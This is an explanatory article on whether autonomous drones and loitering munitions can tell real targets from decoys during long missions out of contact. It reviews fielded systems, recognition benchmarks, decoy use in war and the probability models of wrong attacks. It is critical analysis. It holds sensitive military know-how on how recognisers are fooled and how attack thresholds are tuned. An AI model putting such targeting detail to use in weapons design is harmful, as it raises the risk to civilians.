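# Can an Autonomous Drone Tell a Target from a Decoy After a Long Mission Without Contact? Reliability Requirements and Test Standards

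## What does an autonomous drone do when it is out of contact?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. This wording comes from a United States Department of Defense directive and is now used in the wider debate. Some armed drones meet this definition, and most of those are loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that carry an explosive charge, fly over an area looking for a target and, in most designs, destroy themselves when they strike.

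A pilot flies most armed drones over a radio or satellite link, watching the picture from the camera and sending commands back. Jamming, hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth can all break that link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, calls dependence on the link the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share, since most of them crash or drift off course without it. A drone is out of contact when it can neither send data to an operator nor receive orders, including an order to stop. The gap may last only seconds, as when a steep dive turns the drone's antenna away from its satellite. Business Insider reported such dives from Ukraine, and the news agency UNIAN relayed its reporting in 2026. On a long flight through jamming, the gap can take up most of the mission.

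### One mission, step by step

Before launch, people decide which area the drone may search, which classes of object count as targets, their order of priority, and what happens if the link fails.

During transit, jamming often blocks satellite navigation as well as the command link, so some drones find their position by matching their camera view against stored satellite maps. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team that took a neural-network system for this kind of optical navigation to Ukraine for testing. Map matching does not identify objects on the ground.

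When the link fails, the drone follows a rule that its makers or users chose earlier. Blaze, an interceptor made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, needs a person to confirm every engagement and destroys itself if the link breaks. Other drones continue the mission by keeping to a planned route, flying on towards an object that the pilot marked before the link failed, or beginning a search.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) is a detailed first-hand account of such a search. The Swedish company describes software that detects objects in the camera image, gives each one a class (such as radar vehicle) and a score, estimates its position and stores the result. A rule ranks the stored objects, and the top one becomes the target. If the camera loses sight of the target, the drone flies to its last recorded position and looks again. Once the software detects the target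 there with a score above a set threshold, the drone closes in. In the simplest version of the mission, the drone scans the area, stores its detections and flies home without attacking.

The drone ranks whatever its recognition software has accepted as a target, so a decoy that passes for a high-priority vehicle can go straight to the top of the list. If the drone loses a target, it has to recognise it again, and it could instead choose another vehicle that has arrived in the meantime.

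### Three degrees of autonomy

Newspapers and manufacturers apply the word "autonomous" to drones that do very different shares of this work. It helps to separate three degrees.

The least demanding mode is flight to fixed coordinates. A person chooses a point on the map and the drone attacks it, whatever is there. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that her company compares camera images with a map to make the final correction, and that a human should still take the final decision. Mistakes in this mode come from poor navigation or outdated information. If a missile launcher has moved since the last reconnaissance photograph, the drone strikes its old position.

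With target lock, the pilot marks an object on the live video, and the software follows it and steers the drone into it even after the link is lost. The software can still switch to a neighbouring vehicle by mistake, but it does not have to identify the target as a tank or a tractor, because the pilot has already done so.

With independent target selection, people set the area and the target classes, and the software finds an object, assigns it to a class and selects it for attack. If the software assigns the wrong class while the drone is out of contact, no person will have looked at the object before the drone attacks it. Only this degree of autonomy fully raises the question of whether a drone can tell a target from a decoy.

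The degrees of autonomy are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person selected the formation, so the drones were not selecting targets independently at launch, but they would now have to search for individual tanks and work out which ones had belonged to it. Policy can also change a drone's degree of autonomy. The American company Anduril built its Altius drones to be capable of carrying out a whole attack on their own, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement. When a drone is out of contact, its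 degree of autonomy depends on what its software lets it do when no operator can answer.

### Where real systems stand

Weapons that select their own targets predate the current interest in AI. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition in service since the 1990s, detects and attacks radar emitters whose locations were unknown at launch, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition. However, the Harpy is weak evidence on whether a drone can tell a vehicle from a decoy, because it finds radars by their transmissions. A parked tank emits no such signal, and a camera-based recogniser has to identify it by appearance.

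The autonomy on Ukrainian drones in 2026 is mostly target lock. Russia and Ukraine have both put increasing effort into it since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), and many Ukrainian drones now carry it. A soldier of Ukraine's 58th brigade with the call sign Mex, who hit a tank with such a drone, says in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a strike in which the unit's commander, Heorhii Volkov, ordered the attack after seeing an enemy vehicle on screen, and the lock held even though the link was intermittent. In an American test in Florida in January 2026, one operator likewise assigned the objectives of three drones and authorised their attacks, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator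 Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*.

These cases are good evidence that software can finish an attack under jamming, but they provide little evidence about how well it recognises targets, since people did most of the recognition. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons from combat for a Ukrainian regiment, says that every system now on the battlefield keeps a human in the control loop to a large extent. Bohdan Sas, co-founder of the Ukrainian company Buntar Aerospace, says the final lock and approach are relatively easy to automate. Official descriptions can fail to separate recognition from this final stage. Ukraine's defence ministry, as relayed by UNIAN, says a drone called LITAVR has a system that "identifies the target" and guides the drone to impact, but this wording doesn't make clear whether an operator has already pointed the target out.

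Operation Spiderweb is harder to classify because accounts differ on the roles of AI and the operators. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with drones smuggled nearby in trucks, and by its own count it hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, that AI then kept them on a preplanned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* summarized this in its headline as drones using AI "to find and strike their targets". According to Just Security, however, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. CSIS, as cited in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025), said AI tools were likely critical in training the drones' software. The article adds that these tools enabled the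 drones to spot threats, indicate possible strike points on each one and steer to the targets if the link to the operator failed.

The accounts agree that drones could fly on without a pilot, but they leave it unclear who chose what the drones hit. In Ukraine's version, the operation falls somewhere between flying a fixed route and selecting targets independently. The setting made recognition easier than in open country, because the targets were large aircraft parked on known military airfields. None of the accounts gives the number of drones that lost their link or lists what those drones hit, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

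The clearest public case of a drone choosing its own target by camera comes from Sweden. In January 2026 the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors demonstrated a drone from its ALMA programme (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition), using software from Scaleout. After a person pressed a button to start the mission, the drone searched a snow-covered range for about 200 seconds, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds, according to the timings in Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

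Tom's Hardware wrote that the mission needed no communication, while TechRadar reported that the connection stayed open throughout and a pilot stood by. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* also reports that the human operator could have intervened. These accounts can all be true, because a drone can leave a working link unused. The demonstration is evidence that the drone could complete a short attack without orders, but people could still have stopped it.

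The companies' own accounts are more modest than the headlines. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, a web page that briefly describes the ALMA demonstration, claims that the drone distinguished several target types, ranked them on board and did not rely on a continuous radio link to adjust its flight path. TechRadar found that BAE's release about the event does not mention the strike. Scaleout sets out the search sequence in a longer post, but that post is about what Tom's Hardware treats as a separate trial at Karlskoga, also in Sweden. In it, the company admits that heavy fog challenged its detection models. It gives figures for processing speed and the accuracy of estimated positions, but not for how often the software mistook one kind of object for another. None of these accounts mentions a decoy or a civilian vehicle on the range. A search of a little over three minutes is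 also a poor guide to how the drone would perform over three hours.

Sources disagree on whether any drone has independently selected a target by camera in combat. Ukrainian intelligence called Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, an autonomous munition, and it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS maintains that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked on its own in Libya, but its manufacturer, STM, rejects that description.

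### Two kinds of error

A drone that selects its own targets depends on automatic target recognition, software that uses sensor data to classify whether an object is of a type the weapon may attack. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such software compares the camera image with examples people loaded beforehand, and that it does not understand a situation as an operator does. An object that resembles the examples closely enough can therefore be classified as a target even if it is something else.

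A decoy is an object made or placed so that an enemy will mistake it for a real military target, usually by copying the target's appearance, heat or signals. A false target is anything the recogniser could mistake for a real target, including decoys, civilian objects, friendly vehicles and clutter such as rocks or wreckage. An attack on a decoy wastes a munition and an attack on a bus kills its passengers, but both can result from the same software error, classifying a false target as a real one.

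Each time the drone meets an object, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The recogniser declares a target | The recogniser declares no target |
|---|---|---|
| **The object is a real target** | Correct detection (the chance of this is the detection probability) | Miss |
| **The object is a false target** | False acceptance (the chance of this is the false acceptance probability) | Correct rejection |

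The chances in each row add up to 100 per cent, and the rows are independent. A detection probability of 90 per cent means that the recogniser misses one real target in ten, but it doesn't measure how often the recogniser accepts false targets. Software that declared every object a target would have a perfect detection probability and would be useless, so a manufacturer who reports only successful detections has left out half of the table. Designers can trade one error for the other by changing the score at which the software accepts an object. Raising that score lets fewer false targets through but misses more real ones.

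Losing the link makes a false acceptance more dangerous. A miss has much the same consequence with or without contact: the drone flies on and may return without attacking anything. If the drone falsely accepts a target while in contact, the pilot can refuse its suggestion. Out of contact, the same error leads to an attack unless another safeguard on board prevents it. An expert interviewed by UNN described this risk, giving the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own, suffers a system error on the way and becomes a danger to friendly forces or civilians.

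### Two meanings of confidence

Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a demonstration of Scaleout's software in which the screen showed the designation of a military vehicle and an identification figure of 89 per cent. That figure is a confidence score, which the recogniser attaches to a single decision. It can be read as an 89 in 100 chance that the identification is right only if about 89 in every 100 decisions with similar scores are correct, which testers can check only by comparing scores with what the objects really were. The match between scores and accuracy can also fail when the surroundings change. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TecnoAndroid that a model trained in the desert will not work well in a city. When a model's accuracy drops, its confidence scores will not necessarily drop too.

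Statistical confidence measures how strongly a set of test results supports a claim about an error rate. If testers report 95 per cent confidence that the false acceptance probability is below 1 per cent, they mean that if the true figure were 1 per cent or higher, results as good as theirs would occur in at most one test series out of twenty. The strength of the claim depends on how many false targets the testers showed the recogniser and how closely those resembled what the drone will meet in use. It does not depend on the recogniser's own scores, so software that gave every decision a score of 99 per cent could still fail the test.

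## How does it tell a target from a decoy, and how often is it fooled?

Recognition software only matches sensor data against stored examples, so a decoy can fool it by producing similar data. Public tests do not show how often any armed drone accepts a decoy as a target. The nearest figure comes from *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), a study for the United States Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board. It describes radar recognisers that detected 90 per cent of real targets but also accepted half of the non-target vehicles in the test.

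### From detection to decision

Recognition runs through four steps, and an inflatable tank at the edge of a wood can pass all of them.

To detect an object, the software looks for a patch of the image that stands out from its surroundings. It then classifies the patch, for example as a tracked vehicle rather than a wheeled one, or as a tank rather than a truck. Next, it identifies the model. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) gives the example of telling an American M1 tank from a Soviet-designed T-72, which may be the only way to separate a friendly tank from an enemy one. Finally, the software decides by comparing its confidence score with a threshold and applying the rules that people set before launch. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, has only a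 detection stage, which finds candidate regions in a large image, and a classification stage, which names them.

An inflatable tank stands out from the trees, has the outline of a tank and may copy a particular model of tank, so the software can select it as a target even when every step works correctly. To reject it, the software needs evidence that distinguishes fabric from steel and must have learned to use it.

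Many recognisers also assign each object a type from a fixed list. If the object's true type is not on the list, they assign the nearest one that is. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, call an object that the recogniser should reject a "confuser". They note that neural networks tend to be overconfident about objects absent from their training data, so the output for a confuser can look just like the output for a real target.

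Their method adds a separate check. Near the end of its calculation, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, p₁ to p_J. The feature magnitude is the length of that list treated as a vector:

F = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_J²)

Training raises F for ten types of target and lowers it for three types of confuser. The system then averages F over several separately trained networks and rejects any image whose average falls below a threshold. The test also includes types of confuser that were not used in training, which are harder to reject.

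A check like this catches objects that look unfamiliar, but a good decoy looks familiar and can produce a large F for the same reason a real tank does. Rejecting unknown vehicles and rejecting decoys are therefore separate abilities, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

### What each sensor gives, and what imitates it

A decoy only has to copy the evidence that the drone's sensor collects.

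| Sensor | Evidence it gives | Decoy that imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Shape, colour, markings and shadow | Painted or inflatable copy |
| Infrared camera | Pattern of warm and cool surfaces | Heated copy |
| Imaging radar | Strength and position of echoes, especially from metal | Radar-reflecting copy |
| Radio receiver | Frequency, timing and direction of transmissions | Emitter that sends similar signals |

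A visible-light camera captures the detail that people find easiest to interpret, but it needs light and clear air. An infrared camera works at night and can show that an engine has been running, but its images are less consistent. Ratches notes that the same vehicle can look different by day and by night, between seasons, and after rain or firing. A recogniser that must accept a tank in all these states must accept a wide range of heat patterns, which makes it easier for a decoy to pass as a tank.

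Most of the research below uses synthetic aperture radar, which sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into an image. It works through cloud and darkness. Surfaces that reflect strongly appear as bright points, which shift as the viewing angle changes. A radio receiver like the Harpy's can find a transmitting radar from far away, but the signal alone does not prove that a real launcher is beside the antenna.

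### When a second sensor helps

Combining sensors can help a drone identify decoys, since a painted copy has no engine heat. How much it helps depends on whether the sensors misidentify the same objects.

Suppose that a camera accepts 10 per cent of decoys, an infrared sensor also accepts 10 per cent, and the drone may attack only if both agree. The chance of a joint error is:

P(both accept) = P(camera accepts) × P(infrared accepts, given that the camera has accepted)

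If the errors are independent, the infrared sensor accepts 10 per cent of the decoys that fooled the camera, and the joint error falls to 1 per cent. But if the most convincing painted copies also contain heaters, the infrared sensor might accept 80 per cent of the decoys that fooled the camera. The joint error would then be 8 per cent, hardly better than the camera alone. These figures are illustrative. Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more real targets. If each sensor detects 90 per cent of them and their misses are independent, both together detect only 81 per cent.

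Different sensors are more likely to make independent errors on rocks and bushes than on decoys. Dougherty observes that different things on the ground cause false alarms in different sensors, so combining sensors may reduce false alarms, but adds that nobody had yet quantified the benefit. A rock that looks like a truck to a camera need not be as warm as one, whereas a decoy builder can deliberately copy several kinds of evidence at once. Two recognisers can also share a gap in their training, for instance if neither has seen the local model of tractor.

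Public data are a poor basis for measuring this overlap. *FDCT* (2025), a paper on combining visible and infrared images, uses the DSIAC collection, which has 340,200 visible and 174,600 infrared frames. The frames show only ten classes of vehicle, including two civilian ones, and no decoys. High accuracy on them therefore wouldn't show whether a heated replica of a vehicle can fool both sensors together.

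### How recognisers passed a radar test by learning the ground

MSTAR, a collection of images of ten military vehicles, has been the main public test of radar recognition since the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the late 1990s. In the standard version, networks train on images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and classify images taken at 15 degrees. Scores have long been close to perfect. *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018) reports 2,409 correct answers out of 2,420, or 99.55 per cent.

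A network can get much of that score without seeing the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of MSTAR images 128 pixels wide, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of ground. A modern network trained and tested on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. The training and test images of a given vehicle shared similar ground, so the network could identify the vehicle from the texture of the ground.

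Shaya presents this as confirmation of warnings about the shared background that researchers had given as early as 2004. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found that for four of the vehicle classes, the part of the image containing the target even counted against the right answer. The vehicles can still be recognised, since a network that Shaya showed only the central part of each image scored 98.5 per cent. But the ground was also enough, to a large extent, for a high score, so the headline figure did not show whether a network was using the vehicle or the ground.

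Shaya's network also relied on the background in newer data from ATRNet-STAR, a much larger radar collection covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. With training and test images from the same scenes, the network reached 90.8 per cent accuracy on complete images and 63.3 per cent with the vehicle removed, where guessing would give 2.5 per cent. When it was trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones, its accuracy on complete images fell to 22.8 per cent. Blanking out the background raised this to 30.8 per cent, so in new places the background that had helped the network now reduced its accuracy. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did worse, at 16.8 per cent.

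For a drone searching unfamiliar terrain, the fall from 90.8 to 22.8 per cent matters more than either MSTAR figure. The change of scene may not account for the whole drop, because the two percentages come from different splits of the same images and the second network had fewer training images. Shaya's study also has a single author and one main network design, and its vehicles are cars, vans and trucks rather than tanks. Still, the effect held in every new scene and in repeated training runs, so its direction is hard to dismiss.

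With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from the nearest training angle, from 57 per cent at 15 degrees away to 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

Shaya also tested the network with gaps in its stored library. In the hardest case, 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and ten had them only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network identified those ten correctly in 9.0 per cent of cases and assigned 89.5 per cent of their images to one of the 30 better-covered types. Shaya calls such errors confident misidentifications, but the published figures cover only the network's choices, not its confidence scores. They do show that a gap in the library can lead to a wrong identification, at least where the software has no option to abstain.

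### What camera tests from 2026 measured

Recent camera studies mostly report mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds objects, locates them accurately and classifies them correctly, and falls when it makes false detections. It combines all of these, so a score of 57 does not mean that the detector recognised 57 per cent of the vehicles.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 15 types of military vehicle and then tested it on seven of them under camouflage. Its score fell from 86.6 to 56.8. Foliage and netting lowered the score more than special coatings and covers did, probably because they break up a vehicle's outline. The researchers, most of whom work at the Dutch defence laboratory TNO, then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures.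 This raised the score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, and did not reduce performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. The training set contained no real photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

Camouflage causes the drone to miss real targets, while decoys cause it to accept false ones. If designers lower the threshold so that the drone accepts a tank half hidden under branches, it will also accept less convincing decoys.

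In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, a second European group (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of off-the-shelf public detection models on new military footage from France and Norway that none of the models could have seen in training. The best came close to 30 on average precision, even though they only had to separate people from vehicles. Small objects seen from the air were difficult for all of them. These results suggest that a maker can't just download a good civilian detector, put it on a drone and expect it to work. They don't show how well a detector could do if a weapon maker trained it on its own military images, and the researchers conclude that such training is still crucial.

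The same study merged tanks, cars and vans into one class called "vehicle". That made sense for comparing models trained on civilian pictures, but it means the results cannot show how often a model mistakes a van for an armoured vehicle.

Infrared tests have a further problem when they use simulated imagery. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, used drone pictures to simulate heat imagery, night and poor visibility. Simulation adds variety cheaply, but it may give a poor estimate of how often false acceptances occur. Ratches describes earlier tests in which simulated scenes gave about the same detection probability as real ones but a very different false alarm rate, possibly because the simulated backgrounds lacked the same confusing objects.

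### The test that included the wrong vehicles

The radar evaluation in Dougherty's study is old, but its design suits this question better than most newer work does. Independent testers ran several developers' algorithms on images the developers had not seen. The images showed 12 types of military target and 15 other vehicles against several backgrounds, with some vehicles partly hidden and doors, hatches and turrets in different positions.

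At a setting that detected 90 per cent of real targets, the algorithms misidentified 50 per cent of non-target vehicles as targets, and 90 per cent of those about the same size as a target. They also raised roughly one false alarm per square kilometre from clutter alone, and these accumulate over a long search. At a stricter setting, the algorithms misidentified only 10 per cent of non-target vehicles and the clutter rate fell to 0.02 per square kilometre, but they missed half of the real targets.

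The size result suggests that much of the algorithms' apparent skill came from size differences, such as that between a car and a tank. A full-size decoy removes that clue. Modern networks may well do better than these algorithms, which predate the spread of deep learning. But Dougherty complained that most development and testing failed to examine how well recognisers reject non-targets, and the same complaint applies to the newer public tests.

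| Test | Data | Object types | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dougherty | Radar images withheld from developers | 12 target types, 15 other vehicles | At 90% detection, 50% of non-target vehicles accepted |
| Shaya, MSTAR | 3,203 radar test images | 10 military vehicles | 99.1% correct; 73.3% with the vehicle removed |
| Shaya, ATRNet-STAR | 77,791 radar test images from new scenes | 40 civilian vehicles | 22.8% correct |
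| Stein and colleagues | 303 ground-level photographs of camouflaged vehicles | 7 military vehicles | Score of 56.8, against 86.6 without camouflage |
| Liezenga and colleagues | 3,316 video frames from drones and the ground | People and vehicles | Best score close to 30 |

None of these tests lists a decoy among its objects. The figures use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. Only the first row gives a false acceptance probability.

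Training on look-alikes can help a good deal. In *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), a detector for excavators kept mistaking similar-looking ground graders for excavators. When the researchers added graders to the training data as a separate class, precision, the share of declared excavators that really were excavators, rose from 81 to 91 per cent. Dougherty likewise calls examples of non-target vehicles the surest way to reduce such errors. This works on look-alikes that the developers know about, but an enemy can build a new decoy after training has finished.

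Even a test that includes decoys can mislead if the decoys are easy to recognize. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of missile defence, has documented this for interceptors that must pick out a warhead in space. Its *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests* counts 18 tests of the American ground-based system through 2018 and finds realistic decoys in none of them. According to the group's *Missile Defense Intercept Test Decoys white paper* (2019), the decoys looked very different from the warhead, the interceptor was given information about their appearance beforehand, and testers stopped using the decoys that had proved difficult. Interceptors are not drones, but a drone maker could also test its system against easy decoys and truthfully report that it had rejected them all.

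### Decoys in war

War supplies the realistic decoys that these tests lack, but almost never a reliable count.

During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav forces set out mock tanks, guns and bridges. NATO afterwards credited its pilots with successful strikes on 93 tanks, but Newsweek reported in 2000 that Air Force investigators had found only 14 destroyed tanks on the ground. Yugoslav forces could have towed away damaged tanks, and pilots could have misjudged what their bombs did, so the difference can't be read as the number of decoys hit. The case shows that decoys can complicate an air campaign, but it provides little evidence about software because people chose the targets, often from high altitude.

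Ukraine has used decoys widely since 2022. Its officials told the Washington Post that year that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The claim is plausible, but Ukraine gains from making Russia doubt what it sees. Russia has the opposite incentive and tends to report strikes on real launchers. Calculating a false acceptance probability would require an accurate count of the decoys hit and of those the attacker saw and ignored. And when a human analyst picks a cruise missile's target coordinates from a drone's video, the strike does not test the missile's own recognition.

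Satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Some observers took them for crude protection against small drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. That would fit the benchmark results on unfamiliar surfaces and outlines. But Moore gave no test results with the remark, and failing to recognise a bomber is a miss, not a false acceptance. The tyres are evidence that armed forces expect image matching to be fragile, but weaker evidence of how often it fails.

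Decoys may also become more mobile. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new concept of operations. If decoys could drive, a recogniser could rely less on movement as a sign of a real vehicle.

### What the makers claim

Scaleout claims its software can tell several types of target apart, but the published accounts of its demonstrations give no false acceptance probability for decoys or anything else.

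DARPA's TRACE programme (Target Recognition and Adaption in Contested Environments) aimed to develop an accurate, low-power recogniser that could sit beside an aircraft's radar. DARPA wrote that it was needed because sophisticated decoys and background traffic degrade existing recognisers, false alarm rates were "unacceptably high" for both people and machines, and the software needed impractically large computers. The programme is complete, but DARPA's summary gives no results. The computing problem has eased, since the Swedish drone carried its recogniser on a small Nvidia board, but there is no comparable public evidence that the decoy problem has eased too.

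Dougherty found "no silver bullet" that would dramatically improve recognition in the near term. He judged that the technology of 2005 could readily guide a weapon over the last stretch to a target someone had already chosen, but was not ready for fully autonomous weapon release. That division largely holds in the war in Ukraine, where target lock is common and independent target selection is rare or disputed. Dougherty also warned that developers tend to be overenthusiastic in their performance claims, and called for independent testing before the Air Force bought anything.

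A finding from 2005 is not enough to judge what a recogniser can do in 2026. Makers now have better networks, far more images and, in some cases, several years of combat video. Armed forces may also have much better results than anyone has published. Ratches wrote that an unclassified paper could not include precise figures on the state of the art. But the unpublished results could just as easily be poor. To convince outsiders that its drone can reject decoys, a maker would have to publish how many decoys it showed the drone, how realistic they were, how many the drone accepted as targets, and the drone's detection probability for real targets at the same threshold.

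## Why does a long search turn small recognition errors into wrong attacks?

Suppose a maker published test results showing that its drone accepts one false target in a hundred as real. The risk in a single encounter is small, but each new object the drone meets during a search is another chance for error. If it meets five false targets an hour and there is no real target to find, the chance that it has attacked something by mistake is about 5 per cent after one hour, 22 per cent after five hours and 39 per cent after ten.

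The mathematics behind these figures comes mainly from the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, where researchers studied small munitions that search a wide area and choose their own targets. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) traces the approach to a 1998 paper by David Jacques and Robert Leblanc. Armed forces had traditionally rated a munition by its probability of kill, but Jacques and Leblanc objected that this measure leaves out the difficulty of first searching tens of square kilometres. Their method also counts the missions in which the munition attacks the wrong object or never finds its target.

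### From one object to a whole mission

Let q be the false acceptance probability, so the chance that the drone passes one false target without attacking it is 1 − q. If its errors are independent, the chance that it passes N false targets in a row is (1 − q)^N. With q at 1 per cent and N at 50, that is 0.99^50, or about 60.5 per cent, which leaves about a 39.5 per cent chance of a wrong attack.

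Nobody planning a mission knows N in advance, though planners may be able to estimate an average, n. If false targets lie at random across the area, the number that the drone meets follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent events that occur at a known average rate. The chance of meeting exactly k of them is exp(−n) × n^k / k!, where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Multiplying each of these chances by (1 − q)^k, the chance of passing all k, and adding up the results gives:

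P(no wrong attack) = exp(−n) × exp(n(1 − q)) = exp(−qn)

The mission error probability, when no real target is present, is therefore 1 − exp(−qn).

The mission error probability depends only on the product qn, so a drone that meets twice as many false targets needs half the false acceptance probability to keep the same risk. In the running example, n is 5 after one hour, 25 after five and 50 after ten, so qn is 0.05, 0.25 and 0.5. While qn is small, the mission error probability is almost equal to it. As qn increases, the probability grows more slowly than qn, because some of the drones have already made their one wrong attack.

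Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, expresses the same result in terms of area. The false target attack rate, α, is the number of false targets per square kilometre multiplied by q. The chance of searching A square kilometres without a wrong attack is then exp(−αA). A drone that searches 50 square kilometres an hour, in terrain with one false target for every ten square kilometres, meets five false targets an hour. If q is 1 per cent, α is 0.001 per square kilometre.

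The false target attack rate depends on the place and the target as well as on the software. Jacques expects it to be far lower for a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for one looking for a command van near a highway intersection. A drone's maker therefore can't give one rate for all places and targets.

At the looser setting of the radar recognisers in Dougherty's study, clutter caused about one false alarm per square kilometre. A drone that attacked on every alarm would have a 63 per cent chance of a wrong attack within the first square kilometre. At the stricter setting, it could search 50 square kilometres before the chance reached 63 per cent, but the recognisers missed half of the real targets.

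### When there is a real target to find

A drone that destroys itself when it strikes can make only one attack, so a false acceptance early in the search leads to a wrong attack and also prevents the drone from attacking any real target further along the route. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) calculated both effects together in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*.

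Their first scenario has one real target, which is equally likely to be anywhere along the route. Call the detection probability d. If the target lies a fraction s of the way along, the drone reaches it without having attacked anything else with probability exp(−qns). Averaging over all positions and multiplying by d gives:

P(attack on the real target) = d × (1 − exp(−qn)) / (qn)

The probability that the drone attacks nothing, because it misses the real target and rejects every false one, is (1 − d) × exp(−qn). Subtracting this and the probability of attacking the real target from 1 gives the probability of attacking a false target.

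A looser threshold raises both d and q, so the paper links them with the curve q = d / ((1 − c)d + c), where c describes the quality of the sensor and its software. With c = 1, the recogniser accepts real and false targets equally often and is no better than guessing. Every example in the paper uses c = 100, a convenient assumption that is not derived from tests of a particular weapon.

In the paper's main example, the drone would meet 25 false targets on average. Its chance of attacking the real target is highest when the detection probability is 72.3 per cent. The curve then gives a false acceptance probability of about 2.5 per cent, so the recogniser correctly rejects more than 97 per cent of the false targets it meets. Even so, the drone attacks a false target in 31.8 per cent of missions, the real target in 53.5 per cent, and nothing in the remaining 15 per cent or so.

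If the real target has left before the drone arrives, the chance of a wrong attack rises from 31.8 to 47 per cent, because the drone cannot end its search early by attacking the real target. Outdated intelligence therefore makes a wrong attack more likely even if the recogniser works as well as it did in testing.

Kish's (2005) doctoral dissertation, *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, describes the same example as a half-hour search that encounters false targets at a rate of 50 an hour. That is ten times the rate in the running example, so the running example is fairly easy by comparison.

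The researchers then capped the probability of a false target attack at 20 per cent. The best detection probability fell to 56.3 per cent, but the chance of attacking the real target fell only from 53.5 to 48.3 per cent. Per hundred missions, the cap prevented about twelve wrong attacks and about five correct ones. Most of the missions whose outcome changed ended without an attack.

That looks like a good trade, but the calculation would never produce it without a cap. It only maximises the chance of attacking the real target, so a wrong attack matters only because it uses up the munition, and hitting a school bus counts the same as hitting a rock. If the threshold can change during the flight and there is no cap, the best plan loosens it as the search goes on, until by the end the drone attacks whatever it meets. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. It makes sense for a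 munition that would otherwise run out of fuel unused, but it is indefensible if there are civilians below. It also gains little, since in this scenario a changing threshold did at most 3.4 per cent better than a fixed one. The paper leaves the cap to the designer or mission planner, so the protection of civilians depends on a number set outside the model.

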